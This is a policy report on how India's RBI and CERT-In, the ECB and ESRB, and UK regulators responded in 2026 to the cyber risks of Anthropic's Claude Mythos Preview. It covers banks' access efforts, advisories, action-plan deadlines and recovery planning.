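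The AI-led tests may expose a bank's code, network layout or customer data to the company that runs the model. All About Fintech pointed out that a bank cannot test its defences with AI while keeping AI entirely outside its systems. According to KPMG's summary, the RBI responded by allowing AI tools for security work only through approved and controlled arrangements, with safeguards that depend on how sensitive the data is.

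Banks also had to run these tests without Mythos. Kartik Shinde, a cybersecurity partner at the consulting firm EY India, told Kawale and Panda that banks could start by checking their internet-facing systems with any capable frontier model.

### The search for access

NPCI was trying to get early access for itself and a few banks by 22 April, so that they could find flaws before the model became more widely available. Reuters' sources saw a legal obstacle because Anthropic kept Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States, while a 2018 RBI rule requires payment companies to store transaction data only in India. Testing live systems might involve transaction data, though checking a payment program's code need not.

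The Indian government was soon negotiating with the US government and with Anthropic at its American headquarters. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reported that India wanted "equitable" access so that its critical infrastructure would not be at a disadvantage. Days after Sitharaman asked the Indian Banks' Association to prepare for Mythos, Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reported that officials also wanted Anthropic's models to run on servers in India. The officials argued that banks, telecoms companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI systems hosted abroad.

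Some Indian organisations seem to have received access when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June. Unnamed sources said there were fewer than ten, including both government agencies and companies, but did not identify them (Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said at a press conference on 5 June, more than three weeks before the banks' assessments were due, that to the best of his knowledge no bank had access to Mythos Preview yet (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). Swaminathan J, the deputy governor responsible for cyber security, added that the programme would include selected Indian companies and financial institutions. He said the RBI was still waiting for details and would then decide with the government and other regulators how to use the opportunity. He also said the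 RBI had issued the necessary advisories and remained "fully prepared".

Later that month the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newer models, and India began to worry about keeping access as well as getting it. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, went to Washington and asked for assurances against "abrupt" cut-offs (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). India said Washington had promised continued access to AI (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). But on 30 June Indian government sources said the United States was still working through approvals and wanted some restrictions first (ANI, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026).

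In July Krishnan was still asking for access, which is hard to reconcile with the June report that government agencies already had it. Perhaps a few agencies had access but CERT-In did not, or the US restrictions had interrupted the agencies' access. No official seems to have explained the discrepancy.

CERT-In set up what Krishnan called a "war room", a closed environment where staff used other AI models to look for and fix software flaws. He described it as a "dry run" for Mythos, according to IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). According to the same report, these models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. But ten days earlier, Krishnan had given that figure as the share of the testing that existing models could do (Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026)).

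The difference matters because a model could complete two-thirds of the planned tests and still miss the most dangerous flaws, such as those an attacker can exploit only in combination. Neither report gives test results to support the figure. It may also have been too low for the best models on sale, such as GPT-5.5.

The talks seem to have ended without a public announcement that CERT-In or any named Indian bank had received Mythos. India's commercial ties with Anthropic still grew. By August, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*, customers could use Claude models through Amazon's data centres in India. This met part of the demand for local hosting. On 3 December, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported that the company would open a lab in India whose first projects could include government portals.

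### Did India bar banks from using Mythos?

On 1 May the trade publication Regulation Asia reported that India had barred banks from using Mythos over security fears. *India* (2026), the publication's news page for the country, calls the measure "pre-emptive guidance", and Regulation Asia filed the story under the RBI. Neither the RBI nor anyone else appears to have published an order imposing such a ban.

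The RBI's later statements make a lasting ban unlikely. Five weeks after the report, Malhotra said there were discussions about "Claude and others which hopefully, we will get", and Swaminathan talked about deciding how to use Mythos once it became available. The headline may refer to the advisory of 27 April, which restricted outside AI tools to approved arrangements, or to officials' objections to AI hosted abroad. Either could have temporarily kept a bank from using Mythos without being a ban.

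In May the question was largely theoretical, because Indian banks did not have the model. There is also no sign of a general ban on Anthropic's products in Indian finance. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the head of Anthropic's Indian business said in September that NPCI was building its AI platform on Claude. Banks depend on NPCI's systems and the RBI oversees it, though it is not itself a bank.

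### Binding rules and advice

On 24 June the RBI published draft rules on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a model. Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) says banks would have to adopt a board-approved risk framework, keep an inventory of their models and continuously assess the risks from each one. The draft covers AI systems, including those bought from other companies, and also applies to several other types of financial firm.

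These rules are meant more for a bank whose lending model wrongly rejects applicants or whose fraud detector stops working, and they would do little to stop an attacker with Mythos. The RBI had also been working on AI in finance before Anthropic's announcement. It published a report with 26 recommendations in August 2025, according to the *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a guide by the law firm AZB & Partners.

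The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) took its strongest measure on 31 July, when it issued binding directions on banks' cybersecurity and technology (*Commercial Banks*, 2026). According to a brief by the industry body DSCI (2026), banks must report cyber incidents to the RBI within six hours, and their boards must approve security policies and review them at least once a year. The RBI had earlier published a draft of the directions, but the draft is undated, so it does not show whether the RBI was planning them before Mythos.

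On 26 April, CERT-In published a "high-severity" advisory for organisations generally, warning that frontier models could find flaws, write exploits and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help (Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026)). It followed this on 25 May with a longer blueprint, which advises organisations to patch critical vulnerabilities within hours, according to AZB & Partners' summary.

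In its advisory of 5 May, SEBI named Mythos and set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to study AI-related risks to the securities market. It asked firms to keep checking for vulnerabilities, better secure the connections between their systems and others', and include the abilities of AI models in their risk scenarios. AZB & Partners classifies the document as advisory, but Shinde said that firms regulated by SEBI, like those regulated by the RBI, were "required" to assess their gaps. The disagreement may come partly from the security audits mentioned in the advisory, which fall under SEBI's existing cybersecurity framework.

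The insurance regulator, IRDAI, demanded a written response sooner than the RBI did. It told insurers to review their defences immediately and to report by 22 May on what they had done, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* (2026).

| Measure in 2026 | Addressed to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Sitharaman's requests, 23 April | Banks | Mostly advice |
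| CERT-In's advisory and blueprint, 26 April and 25 May | Organisations generally | No |
| RBI's gap assessment, due 30 June | Banks and other firms the RBI regulates | In practice, yes |
| SEBI's advisory, 5 May | Securities firms | No, apart from existing duties |
| IRDAI's report on action taken, due 22 May | Insurers | Yes |
| RBI's draft on model risk, 24 June | Banks and other financial firms | Not as a draft |
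| RBI's cybersecurity directions, 31 July | Commercial banks | Yes |

### Few published results

The RBI does not seem to have disclosed how many banks met the June deadline, what gaps they found or whether it penalised any of them. Malhotra met the heads of public and selected private banks on 14 July, two weeks after the deadline. Prokerala's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026) says he encouraged them to use AI and stressed the need for strong security and controls.

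In an RBI survey, Indian financial institutions considered AI-enabled attacks their biggest cyber risk over the next 12 months, according to Outlook Money's *AI-Enabled Cyber Threats Seen As Biggest Risk In The Next 12 Months*. They also relied heavily on outside companies for security work, so an incident at one supplier could spread to several institutions. A bank's own gap assessment might not reveal that risk, because the bank may not know who else uses the same supplier.

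In July, a group from several ministries was preparing a national cybersecurity strategy for finance with more than 50 recommendations, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*. The recommendations included common standards for reporting incidents and managing shared suppliers. The banks' assessments were expected to inform the strategy.

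The most visible effect by late November was on hiring. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reported that closer RBI scrutiny was pushing financial firms to recruit chief information security officers, amid a shortage of skilled people. In April, Sitharaman had told every bank to engage the best professionals available, but the shortage may make it hard for smaller banks to compete for them.

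## What did the European Central Bank ask of banks without access?

The European Central Bank (ECB) asked the roughly 110 large banks it supervises directly to submit plans by 31 October 2026 for defending themselves against attackers who use frontier AI. The request came in July, three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. At that point, no euro-area bank had publicly confirmed having the model. In early December the ECB was still assessing the plans and had not disclosed their contents.

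### April and May

ECB supervisors began questioning banks about Mythos in April. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported on 24 April that senior banking and regulatory sources knew of no European financial institution with access, although five large American banks reportedly had it.

Anthropic seemed about to change this. Sources told Reuters that month that European banks might receive the model within days or weeks, after checks that the rollout was secure. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have it. According to Reuters, he argued that this would keep competition fair and help prevent misuse. His point about fairness is easier to accept than the one about misuse, because each additional user creates another way for the model or its findings to leak.

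By 22 May, talks between the EU and Anthropic about access for banks had reportedly stalled, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). That month, Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, acknowledged that the lack of access was a disadvantage. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, responded that it "is not an excuse for inaction".

Both had a point. A bank does not need Mythos to list its machines, install patches sooner or stop an intruder from moving between systems. But large banks write some of their own software, and American banks with Mythos could use it to search that software for flaws, while European banks had no access to it. This disadvantage had shrunk by late May, once GPT-5.5 was on general sale.

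In the last week of May the ECB called in the banks it supervises to discuss the threat. Luis de Guindos, then its vice-president, concluded that banks were broadly not ready. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported on 29 May that American regulators had still set no formal expectations. Banks without the model therefore faced more explicit demands than the American banks that had it.

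### The letter of 7 July

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, put the demands in writing on 7 July. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she told the banks' chief executives that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. She described a long-term change that was not "tied to any single tool", and did not mention Mythos. In her view, AI greatly increased the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones.

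Each bank had to assess how the threat affected it and write an action plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Buch also told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and earlier tests. An annex lists six areas for the plans to cover:

| Area | Timing | Examples of what banks could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Short term | Identify all software, including open-source components; protect internet-facing systems first, then cloud and internal ones |
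| Patching | Short term | Prepare for more patches, and more frequent ones; have enough staff; speed up approval of urgent changes |
| Detection | Short term | Monitor access logs and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in |
| Governance and suppliers | Short term | Check whether budgets and staffing are sufficient; train employees; find out how prepared suppliers are |
| Layered defences | Longer term | Assume that an intruder will get in; divide up networks; replace software that its maker no longer supports |
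| Recovery | Longer term | Test backups; rehearse fast attacks, zero-days and cloud outages; share information with other banks |

The plan and its deadline were mandatory in practice, though Buch wrote only that the plan "should be submitted". Each bank had to submit its plan to its joint supervisory team, the ECB and national officials who oversee the bank and can follow up if it does too little. In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expected. The ECB went further than Canada's OSFI, which had set no deadline, and further than the Bank of England.

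The individual measures were less strict. Buch offered them "for consideration" and did not say how quickly a bank must patch. Even a bank that needed three weeks to install a critical patch could submit an acceptable plan if it explained how it would improve.

The deadline was also late compared with India's. The Reserve Bank of India wanted its banks' assessments and plans by 30 June, a week before Buch sent her letter. By 31 October, nearly seven months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos, and more capable models had come out. Buch told banks to take "immediate and proactive measures" in the meantime, but she set a deadline only for their plans.

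### Demands on suppliers

Much of a bank's technology belongs to other companies. Suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), and many of these suppliers are based outside the EU. Because a few companies dominate the market, a break-in at one of them could affect several banks.

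Buch wrote that banks remain "fully accountable" for the risks of services they outsource. She wanted them to find out whether their suppliers could cope with a faster flow of vulnerabilities and patches, and suggested that contracts should allow for urgent fixes.

Suppose a supplier runs a bank's mobile app under a contract that allows ten working days to install a critical patch. If an exploit appears after one day, customers are exposed for most of two weeks, however quickly the bank patches its own machines. The bank would have to negotiate a shorter limit. It could probably get one from a small software firm, but it has much less influence over a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft.

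### Time for the work

Supervisory checks require many of the same specialists as faster patching. AFME, which lobbies for large banks in Europe, asked the ECB to postpone relevant on-site inspections and simulated attacks, and to cancel that year's IT risk questionnaire. It argued that this would free staff to deal with frontier AI while doing little harm to the ECB's aims.

The ECB granted part of this, moving the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and saying it would consider changes to inspections case by case. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a questionnaire mainly records what a bank says about itself. Inspections and simulated attacks can show whether its defences work, so postponing all of them would have left the ECB knowing less as the threat grew.

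Before Mythos, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (November 2025) already included banks' operational resilience and IT. Mythos and similar models seem to have prompted the action plans and the urgency. The measures are mostly familiar, and the annex refers banks to guidance from elsewhere, including the Canadian Cyber Centre's document on frontier AI and the Five Eyes statement. Buch cited no tests of AI models by the ECB itself.

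### How DORA supports the letter

Buch based her request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. She could therefore present the plans as a way to meet existing duties. DORA and the detailed rules under it have several requirements that matter here:

- A firm's board must approve its framework for managing IT risk, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) points out, and is ultimately responsible for that risk.
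- Firms must scan the systems behind their critical functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week, and set deadlines for installing patches.
- They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
- Firms that supervisors select must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, usually at least every three years.
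- Contracts with technology suppliers must cover matters such as security and the firm's right to inspect the supplier. The firm remains responsible for meeting its own duties.

DORA requires banks to have patching deadlines but lets them set the length. A 30-day limit that seemed reasonable in 2025 might no longer protect a bank in 2026, and in her letter Buch in effect told banks to reconsider such choices. The ECB did not need a new law to do this, though commentators disagreed about whether EU law as a whole was adequate.

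DORA also gives European authorities some direct power over technology companies. The three European supervisory authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, can designate a supplier as critical and examine how it manages its risks. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic.

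None of this gives a European bank a right to use Mythos. DORA regulates a bank's existing suppliers but cannot require a company to become one. Buch suggested AI-based scanning "where appropriate", after an assessment of its risks and with human oversight, and a bank could do this with another company's model. ActuIA complained that European supervisors were pressing banks to use a tool that the supervisors could not obtain for them. This fairly described the imbalance in May but overstates what the ECB eventually asked.

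### The drill with 109 banks

The earlier tests Buch mentioned included the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, in which 109 banks took part. In the scenario, an attack got past all of a bank's defences and damaged the databases of its core systems. The bank had to show how it would respond, keep important services going and restore its data.

All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Only 28 also had to actually recover their IT systems and receive a visit from supervisors. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It wanted them to prepare for a wider range of attacks, make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, and better understand their dependence on critical suppliers.

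The drill was more relevant to Mythos than its date suggests. It began with a successful break-in, so it did not depend on how the attacker got in, and recovery matters most against zero-days. But it could not show whether banks would keep out an attacker using a frontier model or detect one quickly. For most participants, it provided evidence of their plans, not of how their systems would behave.

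It also tested how each bank responded to an attack on its own systems, whereas the main fear in 2026 was of attacks on many banks at once. If 20 banks have to restore their data on the same day, they may all need help from the same cloud provider or the same few security firms. In July, Buch suggested exercises with supplier failures and large numbers of attacks, which would come closer to that situation.

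### The ESRB's warning

On the same day as Buch's letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning about simultaneous attacks. The ESRB brings together central banks and supervisors to watch for threats to the EU's whole financial system. Its general board had rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and raised the rating to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

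The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes how better AI models could lead to financial instability:

1. The models find many more vulnerabilities. Until now such discoveries have been rare enough for software makers to fix them individually, often with 90 days to do so before anyone publishes the details.
2. Banks receive more critical patches than they can test. They must either leave systems exposed or install patches with less testing and risk an outage.
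3. The models write exploits in minutes or hours, where human experts needed days or weeks. Banks lose the time they relied on to keep services running while they made repairs.
4. Attacks hit several institutions at once, or a supplier or open-source component that many of them share.
5. Critical services fail across the system, and people lose confidence in it.

The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Anthropic's open-source scan and its tests with Firefox and Windows support what the ESRB wrote about the number of flaws and the speed of exploits. The last two steps are projections, and the ESRB did not estimate how likely they were. As of the spring, Banco de España, whose governor sits on the ESRB's general board, had seen no evidence of an immediate systemic threat.

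The ESRB also wrote that the models could carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems", a stronger claim than the published government tests justified. By then, Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, but neither had active defenders.

The ESRB expected frontier AI to strengthen defences too, but only gradually over the next few years. An attacker can use a new model immediately, whereas a bank must first test it, fit it into its systems and comply with regulations. Smaller institutions may struggle most, because many security costs are the same whatever a firm's size. The ESRB warned that the weakest institutions could endanger the others.

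The ESRB was also concerned that the leading AI developers are concentrated outside the EU, which exposes the EU to "strategic dependency and geopolitical risk". It called for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models. It opposed limiting access to certain types of institution or selected countries, because this could divide the EU's single market in finance. The ESRB did not name Project Glasswing, which restricted access in much this way.

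The ESRB asked for "adequate and proportionate" access without saying how many institutions that would cover. In the same warning, it expected criminals to obtain comparable models eventually, possibly through leaks or theft. Wider access would help more defenders but also create more opportunities for leaks and theft.

An ESRB warning does not oblige anyone to act, so its practical effect depends on supervisors such as the ECB. The two bodies had evidently coordinated, because the published text of the warning, which the ESRB adopted on 25 June, already mentions the ECB's request for plans by 31 October.

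### Smaller banks and other firms

The ECB did not send its letter to insurers, investment firms or the many smaller banks that national authorities supervise. On 7 July, the three European supervisory authorities backed the ESRB's message and said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what they expected of financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

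The ESAs gave more detail on 31 July. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) encourages firms to scan for vulnerabilities continuously, keep their source code confidential and patch backup systems as well as the main ones. Otherwise, an attacker could use the same flaw to destroy the copies a firm needs to recover. The ESAs said the measures in the annex were examples and added no new requirements.

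They also wanted each firm to act in proportion to its size, complexity and risk. This spares a small lender the expense of a large bank's security department, but it may leave in place the weak links that worried the ESRB. So the authorities asked firms to consider how closely they were connected to others. A small company that processes payments for 50 banks would need stronger defences than other companies its size.

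The authorities had more direct influence over the critical suppliers. They had begun asking these companies how they were managing the risks from frontier AI, and planned to include the subject in their 2027 examinations. Those examinations could cover the large cloud providers that a single bank can do little to influence, but they would come well after the banks' own plans were due.

### What the ECB did with the plans

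The ECB has disclosed little about the plans. On 9 November it told the euro area's finance ministers that it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Buch said much the same on 7 December, EconoTimes reported. The ECB does not appear to have said whether every bank met the deadline, how fast banks intend to patch or how many plans it considered inadequate.

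The ECB has good reason not to publish individual plans, because they amount to lists of each bank's weaknesses. Buch promised only to share the overall conclusions with the banks. But the ECB published general findings from the 2024 drill, and a similar summary would help outsiders judge whether the banks had made progress since de Guindos called them unready.

The ECB's annual review of banks is the best public evidence so far, and it is not encouraging. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on 20 November that the review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These results broadly support de Guindos's verdict, but they do not measure how a bank would fare against Mythos, since a deficiency can be anything from missing paperwork to an unprotected server. The review also provides little information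 about the action plans, which banks had submitted only about three weeks before Walker's report.

### Have euro-area banks gained access since?

No euro-area bank appears to have publicly confirmed access to a Mythos model by early December, but some may have it. The rollout that Reuters' sources expected in April may have reached a few banks, and Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Project Glasswing in June.

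The EU gained access in September, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing the model by 10 September. ENISA could pass on warnings about software that banks use, but banks cannot use its access to search their own programs with the model.

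By the autumn, the lack of Mythos mattered less than it had in April, because a bank working on its plan could buy Anthropic's Fable models or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Fable's safeguards may still block some of the exploit-writing that Anthropic allowed Glasswing members to do, and a bank may need a working exploit to find out which of its many flaws an attacker could use.

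## How did the British authorities respond?

British authorities responded to Claude Mythos Preview mainly with meetings, non-binding guidance and plans for new tests. They set no public deadline for banks. The government's testers had the model early, but the big British banks were still waiting for it in mid-July, three months after Anthropic had said it would reach UK financial institutions within a week.

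### The April talks

The Bank of England discussed Mythos with the industry through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which it chairs jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade body. By 13 April the model was on the agenda for the group's next meeting, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, were to send representatives.

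Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported on 17 April. CMORG was calmer when it met on 22 April. It concluded that the financial industry was "prepared" for such models and for emerging cyber risks in general, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group also agreed that firms should use AI to strengthen their defences and look for ways to automate their response to attacks, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

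The public evidence could not support such a broad assurance. AISI had tested the model only on networks without active defenders, and British banks had not yet been able to try it on their own systems. A month later, the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded that the banks it supervised were broadly not ready.

Raconteur reported that the government was also considering standard tests for the AI models that banks use, after the Bank warned that voluntary monitoring was not frequent or systematic enough. Like India's draft rules on model risk, these tests would do little to protect banks from outside attackers.

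### The joint statement of 15 May

On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told financial firms in a joint statement that they "need to take action". The version on the FCA's website asks firms to:

- make sure that boards understand the risk, and spend money accordingly, including on systems that their makers no longer support
- find, rank and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate
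- keep track of outside software in their networks, including open-source components
- limit what an attacker can reach, and consider AI-enabled defences that work at the speed of AI-driven attacks
- be able to recover quickly from disruption.

A footnote says the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) agreed that it contained no new requirements, but read it as a clear signal of how the FCA wanted firms to apply the existing ones. In this respect, the statement resembles the bulletin Canada's OSFI had sent two weeks earlier.

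The authorities wrote that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. Bailey (2026) was more careful in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. He wrote that success in simulated networks did not prove that the models could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that other evidence suggested they still struggled to work persistently and covertly in real conditions. He added that these limits might not last. The letter describes AISI's results more accurately than the authorities' statement does, although a warning to busy executives has less room for such qualifications.

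CMORG held a webinar for firms on 14 May and published longer guidance in June, which the NCSC helped to develop.

### "In the next week"

Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the British banks seeking access to Mythos in April, according to O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get it "in the next week" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026).

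Six weeks later, UK banks still had no access to the model. Bailey said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", as Milliken (2026) reported in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. He could not explain why the process differed from one AI company to another.

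On 3 June, the day after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, Figueiredo and Gerace (2026) reported in *More financial services firms to get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more financial firms were about to receive Mythos Preview, though not necessarily British ones.

Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and the Treasury's appointed "AI champion" for the industry, told Reuters on 14 July that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the UK operations of American lenders (Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said the week before that the big British lenders had no timeline for getting access.

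White's promise therefore went unfulfilled for the banks that had been asking. The American banks' London offices may have got access through their parent companies, several of which had been using or testing the model since April. Anthropic told Reuters in July that it had begun releasing Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not say whether any British banks were among them.

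AISI's early access gave supervisors an independent view of the danger, but banks could not use that access to check their own software. Bailey complained that the restrictions excluded British banks, but he did not want the model on general sale. He told the Treasury Committee that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk.

By July many firms were already using other AI models for defence, according to Bailey. That month the Bank of England set up a forum where large UK-based banks and the companies that run financial infrastructure could compare their experiences. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) says that the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part, and that the findings the Bank publishes from the forum create no new expectations.

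### Edicts and deadlines

The Bank presented its half-yearly Financial Stability Report on 7 July, the same day the ECB gave euro-area banks until 31 October to submit action plans. Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said of the Bank's approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". He preferred "getting in a room" with firms to share what each knew about vulnerabilities in the system. Canepa noted in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that the Bank had long given banks firm advice on cybersecurity without setting public deadlines.

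Bailey said in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* it was "vital" that firms act on the advice in the May statement (Bailey, 2026).

There is a good case for having banks meet to discuss the threat. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software can help its competitors only if it tells them, and it may speak less freely when a supervisor is collecting evidence against it. The threat also changes quickly, so a plan a bank writes in July may be out of date by October.

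Bailey wrote that the number of newly found vulnerabilities could become a systemic risk even if nobody exploited them, because hurried patching could cause outages. This is a strong argument against a fixed time limit for patching, but a weaker one against the ECB's deadline, which applied only to plans.

A deadline matters most for the banks that would otherwise act last. It gives a security chief a date to show the board when asking for money, and the supervisor a set of plans to compare. It also lets outsiders ask afterwards whether everyone complied. That is harder in Britain, where Bailey described banks' preparedness only in general terms and said the details for individual firms were confidential. Supervisors may well have given some British banks private deadlines, but the public cannot tell.

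The Bank's method probably works best for large banks, which already meet their supervisors and each other regularly. Smaller firms have fewer specialists to send to meetings, and the new forum is only for systemically important institutions. Bailey said the Bank had also contacted smaller firms about frontier AI, but he did not say what it had asked of them. Setting smaller firms a deadline would not have stopped the large ones from sharing what they knew, and the ECB planned to use both methods.

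Neither approach has yet produced results that outsiders can compare. In October the FCA warned that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks from AI (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). The ECB's review the following month also found weaknesses at most of its banks.

### Planning for recovery

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, considered three scenarios for where frontier AI might lead. According to Bailey's letter, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly firms improve at fixing flaws, whether new models help attack or defence more, and how soon criminals get hold of those models. The danger varied between scenarios, but in each, firms might have to deal with many more vulnerabilities.

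British rules already require firms to limit the effects of disruption, on the assumption that some will happen. Bailey's letter raised the possibility of demanding more, as the Bank was considering whether the most critical services needed better means of recovery. It gave two examples. In a "bare metal rebuild", a firm reinstalls a system from scratch on clean machines, isolated from the network the attacker has broken into. A "stand-in facility" provides a minimum level of service in the meantime. If an attack corrupted a bank's payment system, for instance, a stand-in might keep wages and card payments moving while engineers rebuilt the original.

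Both would help against a zero-day, and both would cost a bank far more than writing a plan. In July they were only options.

Bailey also defended the Bank's own security after a Daily Mail article called its cyber defences unsophisticated. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026), he called the claim "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" but declined, for security reasons, to describe the defences.

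### Parliament, suppliers and the bill

In April the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the Critical Third Parties regime by the end of 2026. The regime lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could endanger the financial system. On 10 July the government announced the first four companies under the regime, all American cloud providers, partly meeting the committee's demand. The Treasury's other AI champion, Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, suggested designating AI companies too. Designation might make their services to banks more reliable but, like DORA, would not give banks a right to use Mythos.

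The committee had written to the Bank about frontier AI on 25 June, asking, among other things, who was in charge (Treasury Committee's *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026)). Bailey replied that regulators, the government and the security authorities shared responsibility for cyber resilience in finance, with the Treasury as the lead government department. His description of the system is accurate, but he did not say who would decide if the authorities disagreed during an attack.

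At a Treasury Committee hearing on 14 July, the chair asked Bailey whether risks to financial stability had increased since January. Bailey gave "an unambiguous yes" and named frontier AI as "the big new development", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

Banks also depend on electricity and telephone networks, which financial regulators do not control. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to improve security in critical sectors like these. The government introduced it in November 2025, so it was not a response to Mythos. It had not yet become law when Bailey wrote to the committee in July, and he was optimistic that it would help "if effectively implemented".

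### The autumn guidance and tests

On 19 November the Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) published draft guidance on cyber risk. The guidance explains how existing rules apply to cybersecurity and adds no new ones, according to Shepherd (2026) in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*. Firms have until 26 February 2027 to comment.

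The regulators put their advice on AI in a separate, non-binding document of "effective practices" that is not open for consultation. In it, they ask firms to move from periodic patching to "exposure management", which means watching continuously for weaknesses an attacker could use, starting with internet-facing systems. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the regulators also favour "hot patching", or installing updates automatically without interrupting a service. This would ease the conflict between patching quickly and keeping services reliable, where the software allows it.

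The document is cautious about AI as a defence. It says a model may give different answers when it checks the same system twice, so firms need to verify its findings. British banks had spent months asking for Mythos, but the document says access to an advanced model does not by itself make a bank safer.

In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October than in all but one month of the previous five years, though the count does not show how many of the attackers used AI. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, still defended the light approach, saying, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

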